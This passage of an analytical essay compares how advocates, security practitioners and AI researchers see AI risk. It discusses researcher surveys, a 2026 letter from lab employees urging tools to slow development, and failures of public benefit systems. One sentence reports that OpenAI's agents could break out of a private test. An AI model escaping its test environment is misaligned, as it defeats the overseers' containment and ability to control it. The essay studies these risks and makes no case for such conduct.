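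The way the team found and questioned these people probably raised the figure. It invited 182 researchers, many because they had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The questions about risk came in the last part of a 40 to 60 minute conversation about automated AI research, and people are more likely to call a danger urgent when they have just discussed it for half an hour. The interviews do show the reasoning behind people's answers.

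A newer survey suggests that AI researchers are becoming more opposed to rapid AI development. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the earlier University College London survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025).

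Opposing maximum speed is a milder position than supporting "slowing or stopping", so one would expect more people to hold it. A larger share now supports slowing or stopping, which suggests that opinion has changed, and the incidents of summer 2026 would be an obvious reason. But the difference could also come from who answered, and "slowing or stopping" includes both people who want a few more months of testing and people who want the work to end.

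### A letter from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the results, so society might need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together.

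The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. Their wording, which Fortune (2026) called careful and slightly vague, probably helped to attract signatures from people who disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wanted companies to coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved.

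Unlike a survey, a petition counts only the people who agree, not those who refused, ignored it or never saw it. It is still good evidence that the fear is not confined to outsiders who misunderstand the technology. Signing also carried some risk for people whose employers profit from rapid progress, though a slowdown that applied equally to every company would hurt their employer less than slowing down alone.

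The Trump administration was unreceptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's response: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former Treasury official Connor Martin also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The letter's signatories partly anticipate this objection by wanting tools that would let rivals check on one another, although having these tools would not make China or the United States agree to use them.

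### Whether advocates and researchers really disagree

The evidence does not support the common description of this debate, which neatly divides advocates worried about present harms to ordinary people from researchers worried about a future machine. Shneiderman is a computer scientist, and one of the academics who wanted to put human values first is a professor of electrical engineering. The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that campaigns mainly against superintelligence. The University College London survey found thousands of researchers whose worries resemble those of a consumer organisation.

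Researchers also disagree sharply with one another. Field and colleagues found that people at the leading companies regularly discussed self-improving AI with coworkers, and that their managers encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed this scepticism to academics' distance from the latest systems. Sceptics answered that companies exaggerate to impress investors. Both explanations could be true, and people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

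Advocates and researchers propose more similar remedies than their language suggests. The 25 interviewees were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if an AI system crossed them. One called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", while another thought that verifying compliance would be a nightmare. But almost all favoured greater transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked public bodies for much the same thing in 2021. In a comment on the July letter, the researcher Laura Weidinger raised a concern that either group might have expressed, warning against a race without "assurances on governance, safety or the technology serving the public interest".

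The main disagreement is about priorities. Van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that distracts from urgent present problems. Somebody who agrees with Christiano about the near term would answer that a government can repair its benefit system later but cannot repair an irreversible loss of control. This disagreement affects policy because governments have limited time and money. The EU, for example, started with its duties on developers of powerful models and postponed its oversight rules for benefit systems.

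Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control and 64% think it is developing too fast. All the groups described here could claim this support, so it doesn't help a government choose between an appeals office and a laboratory for testing models.

### Remedies that each account overlooks

The differences are clearest when one compares what each group thinks people are losing and how they could get it back:

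| Who | What people lose | Main cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates in the 2021 exchange | Answers and redress from institutions | Use of systems without proper assessment | Impact assessments, public reports, enforceable standards |
| National security practitioners | Command over fast decisions; the ability to check suppliers' claims | Hostile use, speed, lack of expertise | Decisions reserved for humans; government testing |
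| Researchers who fear advanced AI | The ability to correct or stop the most capable systems | Capabilities that grow faster than understanding | A pause, a slowdown or the tools to arrange one |
| Bryson | Responsibility for decisions | Choices by designers and managers | Records, accountable people, suitable software |

The advocates' remedies depend on a public body knowing about the system and deciding whether to use it. An impact assessment at a benefits office would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents could break out of a private test. The advocates also say little about whether agencies have the capacity to supervise these systems. Even an agency that publishes an excellent assessment promising human review can give its reviewers just two minutes per case.

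The security practitioners' remedies suit rare, catastrophic decisions such as launching a nuclear weapon, where the rule that only a person may decide is clear and almost everyone supports it. A similar rule would not have helped Dutch parents, because officials did make the decisions that ruined them. Those parents needed an explanation and an appeal that worked. Nearly half of the practitioners named legal and regulatory frameworks as a major gap in defending against AI threats, but more of them (59%) named the speed of response. Using AI to respond faster could worsen another risk they fear, because it leaves officials less time to think. Asked about military risks, 62% put AI accelerating decisions beyond human command among their top three.

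A slowdown in frontier AI development would leave existing government systems running. Robodebt used arithmetic, and the Dutch and Amsterdam models were far simpler than anything Hendrycks or Yudkowsky wants to stop. A pause could give agencies time to train staff and improve appeals, but only if somebody funded this work during the pause. It might not reduce dependency, because agencies could keep replacing caseworkers with the models they already had.

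Bryson's remedies address many of these failures, since records and named officials would have helped in both the Netherlands and Australia. But the remedies work only if managers want to keep control or somebody can force them to. Australia's Department of Social Services had written records of its lawyers' doubts and withheld them from the Ombudsman. Such records protect citizens only when a court, auditor or parliament can demand to see them.

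Few of these proposals would preserve an agency's ability to do its work without AI. The security practitioners came closest when they commented on lost skills and missing backups. In the University College London survey, 2.3% of answers mentioned a loss of skills, and some of those were about the researcher's own skills. Experts tend to focus on other areas. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts surveyed by researchers from Queensland and MIT identified national security, finance and information technology as the sectors under severe threat.

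None of these surveys targeted caseworkers or benefit claimants. A caseworker would probably be among the first to notice if nobody in the office could still assess a claim by hand, and a claimant would know whether anyone answered the phone.
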